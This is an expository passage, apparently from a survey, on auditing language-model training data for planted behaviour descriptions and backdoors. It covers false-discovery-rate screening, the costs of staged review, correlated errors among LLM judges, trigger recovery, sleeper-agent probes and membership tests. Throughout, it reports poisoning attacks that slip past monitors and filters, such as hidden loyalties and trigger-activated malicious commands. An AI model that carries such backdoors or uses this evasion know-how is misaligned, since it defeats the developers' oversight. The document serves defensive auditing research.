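In every test where a judge did well, the planted text contained something the judge could recognise once told what to look for. Other data has no such recognisable feature. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences, and the effect of the finetuning data survived all of them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still made a small research model misaligned.

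The filters caught few of the unreadable planted examples in the *Phantom Transfer* data. The word-frequency filters caught between 4 and 5.5 per cent, the judge without a description about 1 per cent or less, and the fully informed judge between 1.4 and 5.8 per cent. The researchers note that such screens flag clean data at about the same rates, so the flags do not help distinguish planted examples from clean ones.

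The planting left some statistical trace. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on examples from the clean dataset and four planted ones, and it assigned new examples to the right dataset about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Over 2,000 examples, that is about 600 correct answers instead of 400, far more than chance could explain. An auditor with such a classifier might therefore recognise a dataset that is planted throughout without being able to pick out individual examples. The auditor would still miss a few hundred planted documents in a large corpus, because a screen that flagged 30 per cent of planted documents and 20 per cent of clean ones would need about 10,000 planted documents in a million to raise an alarm.

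An overt behaviour description must state the behaviour, so an auditor can tell a judge to look for it and reduce false flags with a better prompt or a narrower question. If the planted documents contain no readable description, neither a better prompt nor a different cutoff can separate them from the rest.

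## From flags to a list: review in stages and its cost

Most of the screens with measured error rates would flag far more clean documents than planted ones in a large corpus. A person has to read the flagged documents before anyone deletes them or accuses a supplier, so the auditor needs a rule for how many to put on the list.

### The false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the standard rule for limiting the false discovery rate, which is the share of listed documents that are clean, averaged over many repetitions of the same audit. An empty list counts as zero. Older methods limit the chance of listing even one clean document, which is stricter than an auditor needs, because reading a few clean documents does no harm.

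The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works as follows for ten documents and a limit of 10 per cent:

1. Turn each score into a p-value and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th p-value with *i* × 0.10/10, or 0.01 × *i*.
3. Find the last document in the order that meets its limit. List that document and every document before it.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Meets its limit | On the list |
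|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No | No |

The third document has a p-value above its limit, but it joins the list because the fourth document's p-value is within its limit. If all ten documents were clean, about 10 × 0.038 = 0.38 of them would have a p-value of 0.038 or less. Four documents have p-values that low, so the estimated share of clean ones among them is 0.38/4, or 9.5 per cent. The procedure picks the longest list for which this estimate is at most 10 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, an older method, would apply the limit of 0.01 to every document and list only the first two.

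Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate stays within the limit regardless of how many documents are planted or how high they score. In a clean corpus every listed document is a mistake, so the list is empty at least 90 per cent of the time. The proof still holds if planted documents resemble each other, but clean documents that are near-copies of each other violate its assumptions.

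*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* proves the same limit for p-values that all come from one trusted set, if the trusted documents are interchangeable with the clean ones under audit. In a test on medical questions and answers, the trusted set contained too many long answers to meet this condition, and the false discovery rate exceeded 10 per cent in one setting.

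The guarantee covers the average over many audits, so a particular list can be worse. It also doesn't limit how many planted documents the list leaves out.

### Why the list may be empty

Suppose a million documents include 5,000 planted ones, and *μ* = 1. The planted documents shift the average score by five standard deviations, so the auditor can be sure they are there. But with a 10 per cent limit, a document can be listed alone only if its p-value is at most one in ten million. By a rough calculation, the procedure returns an empty list in five audits out of six.

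Cai and Sun (2017), in *Optimal Screening and Discovery of Sparse Signals*, explain when this happens. An auditor can reliably single out even one planted document only if the highest planted score exceeds the highest clean one, which requires *μ* above about √(2 log *n*) − √(2 log *k*). This threshold is 1.1 for 5,000 planted documents and 1.9 for 250. If *μ* is between this threshold and the lower one for detection, an auditor can tell that a corpus contains planted documents but cannot reliably identify any. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, prove that a similar gap exists for finding the watermarked words in an edited text.

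As the signal gets stronger, the procedure first produces short, incomplete lists and only later complete ones. With 250 planted documents and *μ* = 3, it lists about 12 documents, one of them clean, and misses nearly 240 planted ones.

A small trusted set can also leave the list empty, because it limits how small the p-values can be. With 1,000 trusted documents, the procedure lists nothing unless about 10,000 of the million documents score higher than every trusted document. A list of 250 requires p-values of 0.000025 or less, which requires at least 40,000 trusted documents.

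*A Statistical Framework* compared detection with listing on a related problem, finding out whether a model had trained on given documents. When half the scientific papers in a collection had been in the training data, the test on the whole collection detected this in about 75 per cent of collections of 30 papers and nearly all collections of 100. The Benjamini–Hochberg list, with the false discovery rate limited to 10 per cent, contained fewer than a tenth of the papers the model had trained on. For medical records, where individual scores were much more informative, the list contained about three-quarters of the records the model had trained on.

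### Two stages

An auditor can get a better list by screening everything with a test that takes little effort, then screening what remains with one that takes more. The two stages have different aims, as Cai and Sun describe in drug discovery, where laboratories test huge libraries of chemicals. Nobody goes back to the compounds discarded in the first stage, so it should lose almost no active ones. The last stage should let through almost no inactive compounds, because the work that follows is expensive.

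Suppose 250 of a million documents are planted. A small classifier with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent screens all the documents. An LLM judge with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent then reads only the documents the classifier flagged.

| | Planted | Clean | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 250 | 999,750 | 0.025% |
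| After the classifier | 225 | about 10,000 | 2.2% |
| After the judge, unrelated errors | 180 | 10 | 95% |
| After the judge, shared errors | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |

The third row assumes that the judge is no more likely to flag a clean document if the classifier has flagged it. In the last row, the judge flags 10 per cent of the clean documents that the classifier flagged, instead of 0.1 per cent. This is the worst case for a judge with these rates, because the judge would flag about 1,000 clean documents over the whole corpus, and here the classifier has flagged all of them too.

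Shared errors matter much less among the planted documents. The judge alone would catch 200 of the 250, and the classifier misses only 25, so between 175 and 200 reach the final list, depending on how much the two stages' misses overlap.

The same calculation works with odds. Each flag multiplies the odds of a document being planted, and the multiplier is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 4,000. The classifier multiplies them by 90 and the judge by 800, which gives 18 to 1. If the judge shares the classifier's errors, it multiplies the odds by only 8, and the final odds are about 1 to 5.5.

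The auditor can find out which case applies by running both stages on trusted clean text. Of 100,000 trusted documents, the classifier would flag about 1,000. The judge would then also flag about one of these if the errors are unrelated and about 100 if they overlap completely. Testing the judge alone on a random sample of clean text would not distinguish the two cases, because its overall false-positive rate is the same in both.

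### What the review costs

The following prices are invented round numbers. A document has 1,000 tokens, the classifier costs one cent per million tokens, and the judge costs $2 per million. A reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each document, which comes to $2 per document.

| | Classifier | Judge | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | $10 | – | $20,400 | $20,410 |
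| Judge only | – | $2,000 | $2,400 | $4,400 |
| Both, unrelated errors | $10 | $20 | $380 | $410 |
| Both, shared errors | $10 | $20 | $2,360 | $2,390 |

The reviewer is the largest cost in every row. With two stages and unrelated errors, the reviewer would still be the largest cost if both models cost ten times as much. Adding the classifier always saves nearly all of the judge's cost, but it saves reading time only if the classifier and the judge make different mistakes.

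Costs grow with the corpus even when the number of planted documents stays fixed. For 260 million documents, about the size of Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, the classifier would cost $2,600 and the judge $5,200. The final list would contain 180 planted documents, along with 2,600 clean ones if the two stages' errors were unrelated or 260,000 if they were shared. Reading the longer list would cost about $520,000, so an auditor would need a third stage.

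Adding a stage doesn't always help. In the weapons-filtering experiment of Chen, Tucker and colleagues, adding a prompted model after a finetuned classifier removed the benefit of filtering. Cai and Sun examined a search for Alzheimer's drugs among 51,840 compounds, of which they estimated 451 were active. They had three measurements of each compound and used one per stage. The first two stages, each meant to lose at most 10 per cent of the active compounds, still left 21,311. The final stage cut the list to 67 but missed an estimated 87 per cent of the active ones. One measurement per compound was too noisy at each stage. They calculated that cutting the library to 4,000 without losing strongly active compounds would take three measurements of each compound in the first stage, and that keeping the weaker ones too would take six.

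### Measuring again where it matters

Repeated measurement can be very effective when an auditor concentrates it on the most promising items. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) divides a fixed measuring budget among several rounds. The first round measures every item crudely and discards those that score below zero, which removes about half the clean items but few of the planted ones. The next round measures each remaining item more precisely because there are fewer of them. The total budget is no larger than the one needed to measure every item once at ordinary precision.

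In the auditor's example with *μ* = 2.8, the six rounds and budget split that Haupt and colleagues recommend give the first round a quarter of the budget. Its noise is therefore twice the usual level, but 92 per cent of the planted documents still score above zero. After five rounds, about 215 of the 250 planted documents and 31,000 of the clean ones remain. The last round gets another quarter of the budget, which is enough to measure each remaining document as precisely as an average of eight ordinary measurements. This raises *μ* to about 7.9, which separates the two groups almost perfectly. A single measurement of every document would need a *μ* of about 5 to produce a comparable list.

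With a single round of measurement, a reliable list requires a signal strength that grows as √(log *n*). Haupt and colleagues prove that distilled sensing can produce a reliable list if the strength grows with *n*, however slowly, and that a constant strength is enough for detection. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) shows that adaptive methods can come close to the theoretical limits. But the constant strength in its guarantee for distilled sensing is 4 when the budget allows one measurement per item. With 250 planted documents in a million, the detection boundary without adaptive measurement is 1.7, so the advantage for detection is proven only for much larger problems. The gain in finding the planted documents is more relevant here.

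Later methods use the budget better. Cai and Sun point out that discarding half the items in each round is often too cautious. In their simulation with a million items, about 16,000 signals and *μ* = 3, distilled sensing kept 508,000 items and 99 per cent of the signals after the first round, while their own method kept 30,000 items and 95 per cent of the signals. Feng, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control*, calculate how many measurements to make in each of two stages when the total budget is fixed.

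Distilled sensing also does not reuse measurements from earlier rounds. Wang and Sun (2017), in *Multistage Adaptive Testing of Sparse Signals*, keep all measurements and use them to update the probability that each item is clean. They stop measuring an item once that probability is low enough to list it or high enough to discard it. Suppose an auditor wants a list that is 90 per cent correct and misses at most 10 per cent of the 250 planted documents. Under their formulas, the auditor would list a document once the chance that it is clean fell below 10 per cent, and discard it once the chance that it is planted fell below about 1 in 40,000, a tenth of its starting value.

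### Rereading the same document

All these results assume that the noise in each measurement is independent. This is nearly true when a chemical test is repeated on the same compound, but usually not when a judge rereads the same document. A judge that mistakes a satirical post about chatbots for a planted description will probably do so again, because the text itself causes the mistake. Averaging removes only whatever part of the error changes between readings.

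If the errors of any two readings have correlation *φ*, then *m* readings are worth

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. However large *m* is, this never exceeds 1/*φ*, so rereading cannot raise *μ* by more than a factor of 1/√*φ*. In the distilled-sensing example, eight readings in the last round raised *μ* from 2.8 to 7.9. With *φ* = 0.5 they would raise it only to 3.7, and a judge that always gives the same score has *φ* = 1 and gains nothing. Discarding documents between rounds makes matters worse, because the clean documents that survive are the ones with misleading text.

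Using several different judges helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The result hardly changed with different prompts. For human annotators, Kohli's measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. This is a reason to make the last reader a person instead of another model.

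Changing the model family lowers the correlation between judges more than changing the prompt does. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But among the strongest models, switching suppliers may not lower the correlation enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 among three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when they chose the better of two answers. The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

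Even a correlation of 0.07 has a large effect when errors are rare. In the two-stage example, if the classifier also flagged every clean document that the judge wrongly flags, the correlation between their errors would be only 0.31. At 0.07, about 230 clean documents would reach the final list, instead of 10 if the errors were independent, and precision would be 44 per cent instead of 95. However, the published correlations come from tasks on which models often err, so they may not hold for mistakes made once in 1,000 documents.

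A weaker model also makes more mistakes of its own. On one of the two datasets Hossain and colleagues used for this comparison, adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes. But the majority vote of the three frontier models from different suppliers was still more accurate, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5 for the larger panel.

### Evidence from outside the text

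Evidence from outside the text can separate documents that every judge confuses. The most obvious example is provenance, the record of where a document came from and how it reached the corpus. Its source and date already helped with clusters. An auditor can also check whether the suspicious passage was on the page from the start and, if the site keeps an edit history, who added it and whether other editors later removed it.

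Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of planted documents and 2 per cent of clean ones come from an account with no other history. Keeping only documents from such accounts would reduce the 1,180 left after two stages with shared errors to 144 planted and 20 clean ones. Precision would rise from 15 to 88 per cent, which is higher than adding a third judge with mostly the same errors could achieve. The 2 per cent has to be measured on clean documents that passed the earlier stages, because genuine chatbot enthusiasts may open accounts just to write about chatbots.

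Provenance is quick to check only if someone recorded it. If the corpus stores text without addresses or dates, the auditor has to search for each page again, and some pages will have changed or disappeared. It therefore makes sense to check provenance late in the review, when a few thousand documents remain, unless the developer kept the records from the start.

For each flagged document, an auditor can also search the rest of the corpus for others that make the same claim in different words. As with clusters, many close matches suggest planting but could also be advertising, so this evidence works best together with provenance.

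Searching for neighbours can also recover documents that the earlier stages discarded. In the two-stage example, the classifier and judge missed 70 of the 250 planted documents, and further review of the documents they passed would not find them. But once a reviewer has confirmed a few of the other 180, the auditor can search all million documents for the name of the assistant they describe and the claim they make about it. This takes about as much compute as running the classifier again. The false-positive rate of this narrower search depends on how much innocent text mentions the same assistant, so it would be very low for an invented name and much higher for a well-known product.

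## Evidence from the trained model

All the methods so far examine the text of the corpus, but an auditor can also examine the trained model. A few hundred planted documents are a tiny share of a large corpus. If they work, though, they change the model's behaviour, and that change need not shrink as the corpus grows. But the model may show the change only on certain inputs, and the auditor has to find one of them.

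### Does effective poisoning leave a trace?

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that one kind of attack on image classifiers can be detected if it is effective. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the trigger.

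Their test needs two models, one trained on data known to be clean and one trained on the suspect data. For a new image it works as follows:

1. For each possible label, calculate a p-value: the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the image fits this one.
2. Keep every label with a p-value above a cutoff *ε*, say 0.05. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the labels kept include the right one at least 95 per cent of the time.
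3. Do this with both models, and flag the image if they have no label in common.

With two clean, independent datasets, both models would keep the right label at least 0.95² of the time, so the test would flag at most about 10 per cent of images. If a poisoned model is shown a stop sign with the patch, it might keep only "speed limit" while the clean model keeps only "stop sign", and the test would flag the image. The theorem is that effective poisoning pushes the probability of agreement below (1 − *ε*)², however much computing power the attacker has.

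Much of this follows from the definition of "effective". Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective only if the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned model rules out all the others, and in that case the two models cannot agree. The experiments are more informative, because they show how closely detection follows the attack's success. These results are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, with a cutoff of 0.05:

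| Share of training images altered | CIFAR-10: attack succeeds | CIFAR-10: patched images missed | GTSRB: attack succeeds | GTSRB: patched images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 1.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 88% | 27.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 99.6% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 99.98% | 1.7% |

The test never flagged more than 1.6 per cent of clean images. It also caught most cases of a subtler attack, Witches' Brew, which slightly changes many images so that the model misclassifies one target image that was left unchanged. Over 100 pairs of models, the attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time, and the test missed 9 per cent of cases, with a false-flag rate of 3 per cent.

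However, the test flags inputs rather than training examples, and the researchers gave it images that already had the patch. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would first have to come across an input that contains it. Khaddaj and colleagues had also concluded that detection is ill-defined without some assumption, and here the assumption is that the auditor has a clean dataset to trust. In the patch experiments, the suspect data were that same dataset with some images altered, a much closer match than an auditor of web text could expect.

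Esfandiari and colleagues don't establish how much clean data the test needs, or whether some attacks are undetectable without it. They also don't rule out planted examples with exactly the same distribution as clean ones. Their definition covers attackers who alter existing examples but not attackers who add new ones, which is how someone would plant behaviour descriptions. A language model that writes free text also has no short list of labels to compare.

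### Recovering the trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor will want to know what triggers it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot choose a secret trigger rule that nobody else could work out if the rule enters training only through the labels of planted examples. A rule that secret would resemble a digital signature, which only the holder of a key can produce.

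The proof starts with a training procedure that installs the rule from *m* labelled examples. The resulting model can tell triggers from other inputs, so the procedure has learned the rule. A defender with *m* labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy. So nobody can install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. Earlier theory, including work by Manoj and Blum (2021), had analysed poisoning with learnable rules, and Kaneko's result shows that poisoning cannot install any other kind.

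Kaneko tested two secret rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 planted triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Under the hard rule, both sets of models performed at chance. The attacker's models had fitted 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples, but only by memorising them.

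The result is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists, since an auditor with hundreds of labelled triggers has already found the backdoor. Kaneko also tried starting from the model alone, using Piccolo, an existing method that searches for strings likely to set off the behaviour. This worked well when the trigger was one string or a pair that had to appear together. For combinations of three to eight strings, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples as with correct labels. For combinations of ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

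The theorem does not cover behaviour descriptions, because they put the rule in the text of the documents instead of the labels. Anyone who finds an overt description can read the rule. By contrast, researchers have built some backdoors with cryptographic protection by writing them directly into a model's weights.

### Average quality

Planted documents could also be detectable if they make the model slightly worse overall. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a share *ε* of the tokens. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a clean model of the same design, trained for the same time. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* varied with model size and training length.

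They also prove that in any sufficiently smooth training problem, *a* should generally be 2. Training moves a model's parameters to a low point of the loss, where the surface is nearly flat. A small share of planted text shifts the parameters by about

−*ε* *H*⁻¹*g*,

where *H* is the curvature of the clean loss and *g* is the difference between the average gradients of planted and clean text (a gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest). Near a flat bottom, the loss rises with the square of the distance, and therefore with *ε*². The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, which they explain by heavy-tailed curvature and limited training time. By their account, the exponent starts near 1 early in training, then falls in smaller models and rises to between 1 and 2 in larger ones.

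Suppose that corrupting 1 per cent of the text raises perplexity by 5 per cent (an invented figure). If *a* is 1, corrupting one part in a million raises it by 0.0005 per cent, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.00005. If *a* is 0.5, the increase is still only 0.05 per cent. Both results extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which corrupted larger shares of the text than backdoor studies do, and Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for very small shares. An audit based on this comparison would also need a clean twin of the model, which a developer would use instead if they had it.

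Benchmark scores do not help detect the planted data either. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard tests after pretraining with planted data, compared with 58.3 per cent without it. After all further training, the models that had learned from descriptions chose the right command more often than the clean model did (67.2 against 64.6 per cent) and reproduced the full reference answer slightly less often (11.5 against 11.9 per cent). Yet this group includes the models that ran the malicious command on most prompts containing the file-path trigger. Without a trigger, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of replies. At that rate, an auditor who knew which command to look for would need about 5,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

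The formula for the parameter shift also shows why an auditor should test specific behaviours. Clean loss is at a minimum, so it changes only in proportion to *ε*², while the probability of replying in German, which is not at a minimum, changes in proportion to *ε*. When the planted share falls from 1 per cent to one in a million, the change in behaviour shrinks 10,000-fold and the change in clean loss 100-million-fold. This scaling holds only for small, smooth changes, and some backdoors appear abruptly as the number of planted documents rises. Still, planted documents affect the behaviour they describe far more than they affect average quality, so the auditor has much to gain from guessing which behaviour to test.

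### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger measured how much a good guess helps. They audited their models with the hidden loyalty to a politician in five ways:

- asking directly about hidden loyalties
- starting the model's answer for it
- starting a private scratchpad in which it plans an answer
- prompting it without the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Each method used ten handwritten prompts three times each. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit with prompts that reflected different amounts of knowledge, and checked every apparent success by hand. The table gives the highest success rate of any method on any model. The last column covers the three models whose planted data they had diluted with ordinary conversations.

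| What the auditor knows | Main models | Diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also which users set off the behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| Also whom it favours, but not which users | 17% | 3% |

None of the 3,150 replies in the first three rows was a success, even though the same models showed the behaviour in more than half of the test conversations written to elicit it. The 17 per cent figure is rough because it represents five replies out of 30, but knowing the politician clearly helped more than knowing the kind of user.

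Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which a language model holds conversations with the model under test. Given full knowledge of the politician and the users, Petri triggered the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, so an auditor needs a comparison. For the handwritten prompts, Lamerton and Roger made one by substituting four other politicians' names. The 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent of the time for the others.

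In principle, an auditor could run such a comparison for every plausible beneficiary and every kind of user. Testing 200 beneficiaries with 50 kinds of user, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations, and some combinations would stand out by chance. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical for this reason.

In this experiment, the planted behaviour was easier to detect in the training data than in the model, because the LLM judge picked out planted conversations without knowing about the politician. But planted conversations made up at least 3 per cent of the judge's samples. If only one conversation in a million were planted, the judge would almost never see one, while an auditor of the model would face much the same search as in this experiment.

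### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the model's weights does not have to rely on its answers. Lamerton and Roger describe a blind exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to find those objectives. Direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objectives. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. An investigator can look up which features respond to a topic and read the texts that activate them most.

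Lamerton and Roger also cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that survives safety training. A linear probe, which measures a single direction in the model's internal activity, was enough to detect when the backdoor was active. It is an open question whether this works on models trained to evade probes, and Lamerton and Roger did not try internal methods on their own models.

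A probe that reacts when a backdoor is active works only if someone supplies the trigger, as does the test of Esfandiari and colleagues. Searching the model's features for topics doesn't require the trigger, because a feature for a politician or a company could raise suspicion even on ordinary prompts. However, a model has features for many politicians and companies, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with a backdoor.

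### From a behaviour back to documents

Once an auditor has found a strange behaviour, the question is which documents caused it. Influence functions estimate how much each document contributed, and they follow from the formula for the parameter shift. Let *f* be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a German reply to a certain prompt. A single document *z* has a weight of about 1/*n* in the training data, so its approximate effect on *f* is

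−(1/*n*) ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*),

where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on that document and ∇*f* is the gradient of the behaviour. The score is high when training on the document moves the parameters in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. The auditor calculates it for every document and reads those at the top of the list.

This is a suspicion score like any other, but it measures a document's effect instead of its appearance, so it could pick out documents such as the lists of archaic bird names, in which a judge would see nothing wrong. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *H* has more than 10²⁰ entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. Calculating a gradient for every document also takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once. An auditor could avoid most of that by first running a screen that needs less computation and scoring only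 the documents it flags.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but large models stop training well before one. Halder and colleagues argue that planted text has most of its influence in directions where the loss is almost flat, and those are also the directions in which a small error in *H* causes a large error in *H*⁻¹. The formula also assumes that the effects of documents add up, which is not always true. The backdoors in *Homeopathic Learning* needed clean examples as well as planted ones, so part of the cause lay in documents that nobody planted.

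Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, are an alternative that takes less compute and needs no gradients. The auditor first records the model's internal activity while it shows a trait, such as flattery, and while it does not. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with the trait. The auditor then runs each training document through the model once and measures how far the resulting activity lies along that direction. The auditor has to name the trait in advance. The method also suits demonstrations of a trait better than descriptions of it, because an article stating that an assistant flatters its users may not contain any flattery.

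Sometimes an auditor can trace a behaviour to its source without any of this. The early version of Claude Opus 4, for example, repeated details from the stray transcripts in its training data. Such details are good evidence because few other documents contain them, and an auditor can search the corpus for them. A habit of replying in German would not provide distinctive text to search for. There were also 600 times as many transcripts as the 250 documents that auditors worry about, so the case doesn't show that a behaviour planted by a few hundred documents would be as easy to trace.

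The most direct way to check any explanation is to retrain the model without the suspected documents. Berglund and colleagues did a small-scale version of this when they compared two copies of LLaMA-7B. Repeating a large model's pretraining is usually too expensive, but a developer can often repeat the finetuning.

### Testing whether a model saw particular documents

An auditor without the corpus may still have suspected documents, such as 250 pages from one website, and can use a membership test to check whether the model trained on them. Unlike a screen of the corpus, this test can start with a set in which every document is planted. If the test's score has efficacy *e* and the model saw all the documents, the planning formula of Shihab and colleagues gives the number needed as (2.486/*e*)², which is about 32 documents at an efficacy of 0.44 and about 620 at 0.1.

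The usual scores measure how well the model predicts a text. Perplexity tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. Min-k% uses only the least predictable tokens, on the theory that the model will give even these a higher probability if it was trained on the text. A third method, CDD, doesn't need probabilities. It samples many answers to the same prompt and checks whether they are nearly identical, as they would be if the model had memorised one.

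Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, compared these methods on models with 70 to 410 million parameters, finetuned on mathematics and programming problems that included some test problems repeated once, five or ten times. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. On the largest model, perplexity was more than 55 per cent accurate in 26 of 27 setups, Min-k% in 25 and CDD in 7. CDD worked only when training had made the model repeat itself almost word for word. When Sela updated just 0.2 per cent of the parameters for three passes through the data, CDD did no better than guessing, even for problems repeated ten times, while perplexity was 67 to 78 per cent accurate.

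These accuracies are somewhat inflated, because Sela chose each method's cutoff on the same problems used to measure its accuracy. Searching the training data for matching three-word sequences was right every time, so an auditor who can get that data does not need a membership test.

All these methods test whether a model has memorised a text, but a model can learn from a text without memorising it. This is a particular problem with behaviour descriptions, because the varied rewordings that teach a behaviour best are harder to memorise than repeated copies. Such rewordings may therefore be among the hardest documents to recognise in a membership test.

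The injection experiments of Shihab and colleagues show that such a test can easily mislead. For every model trained further on data with injected benchmark questions, they trained a control model the same way without those questions, and they repeated this five times. When they injected only the answers, the model seemed to treat those items differently from unseen ones, with an efficacy of 0.19. The control models showed the same difference, so the injection did not cause it. An outside auditor, who has no control model, could have mistaken the difference for evidence of injection. When they injected shuffled questions or only the answers, no sample size they tried gave 80 per cent power.

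The planning formula, which had already proved too optimistic, typically prescribed about 60 per cent of the items needed. The shortfall arose in converting efficacy into a sample size, not in estimating efficacy. In one set of tests, the efficacy estimates differed by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.35 between the planning data and the audit data. The conversion probably failed partly because the bell-curve approximation is poor for samples as small as the 8 to 42 items that the formula prescribed. The test was also stricter than it needed to be, with false-alarm rates of at most 1.3 per cent instead of 5. Shihab and colleagues did not separate the effects of these two causes.

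Their certificate, the lower bound on the contaminated share that never rose above zero in their tests, uses scores between 0 and 1 and divides one gap by another:

- the average score of the suspected items minus that of items known to be unseen, reduced by the margin of error of both averages
- the average score of items known to be seen minus that of items known to be unseen, increased by the margin of error of both

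With 512 items in each group, each average has a margin of 0.068. If the model had seen a fifth of the suspected items, seen items would have to score 0.68 higher than unseen ones, most of the scale, for the bound to rise above zero. The researchers estimate that certifying a share of 10 to 20 per cent would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items per group. A positive bound would be trustworthy, but a bound of zero is not evidence that the model hasn't seen the documents.

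*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* addresses another problem, that only a few passages of a long document may be familiar to the model. The method splits each document into passages and calculates several familiarity measures for each. It then weights these measures using documents known to be in or out of the training data, and pools the evidence from the passages with a Cauchy combination, in which one very strong result counts heavily.

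Suppose a book has 34 passages, one with a p-value of 0.001 and the rest with 0.5. Converting the p-values to z-scores and pooling them gives a combined p-value of 0.30 for the book, while a Cauchy combination gives 0.034. For a set of documents, the framework compares the whole distribution of scores with that of documents known to be unseen, so it can detect a slight shift across many documents even when no single one is suspicious.

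Its test on books compares classics from 2021 or earlier, which it treats as seen, with unseen books from 2023, so a difference in scores could reflect the age of the writing. The test on scientific papers avoids this problem because the training set and the held-out papers come from an official split of one collection. The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services do not provide, and some documents whose membership in the training data is certain. The paper suggests getting those membership labels from the developer, but a developer willing to disclose which documents it used could let the auditor search the corpus directly.
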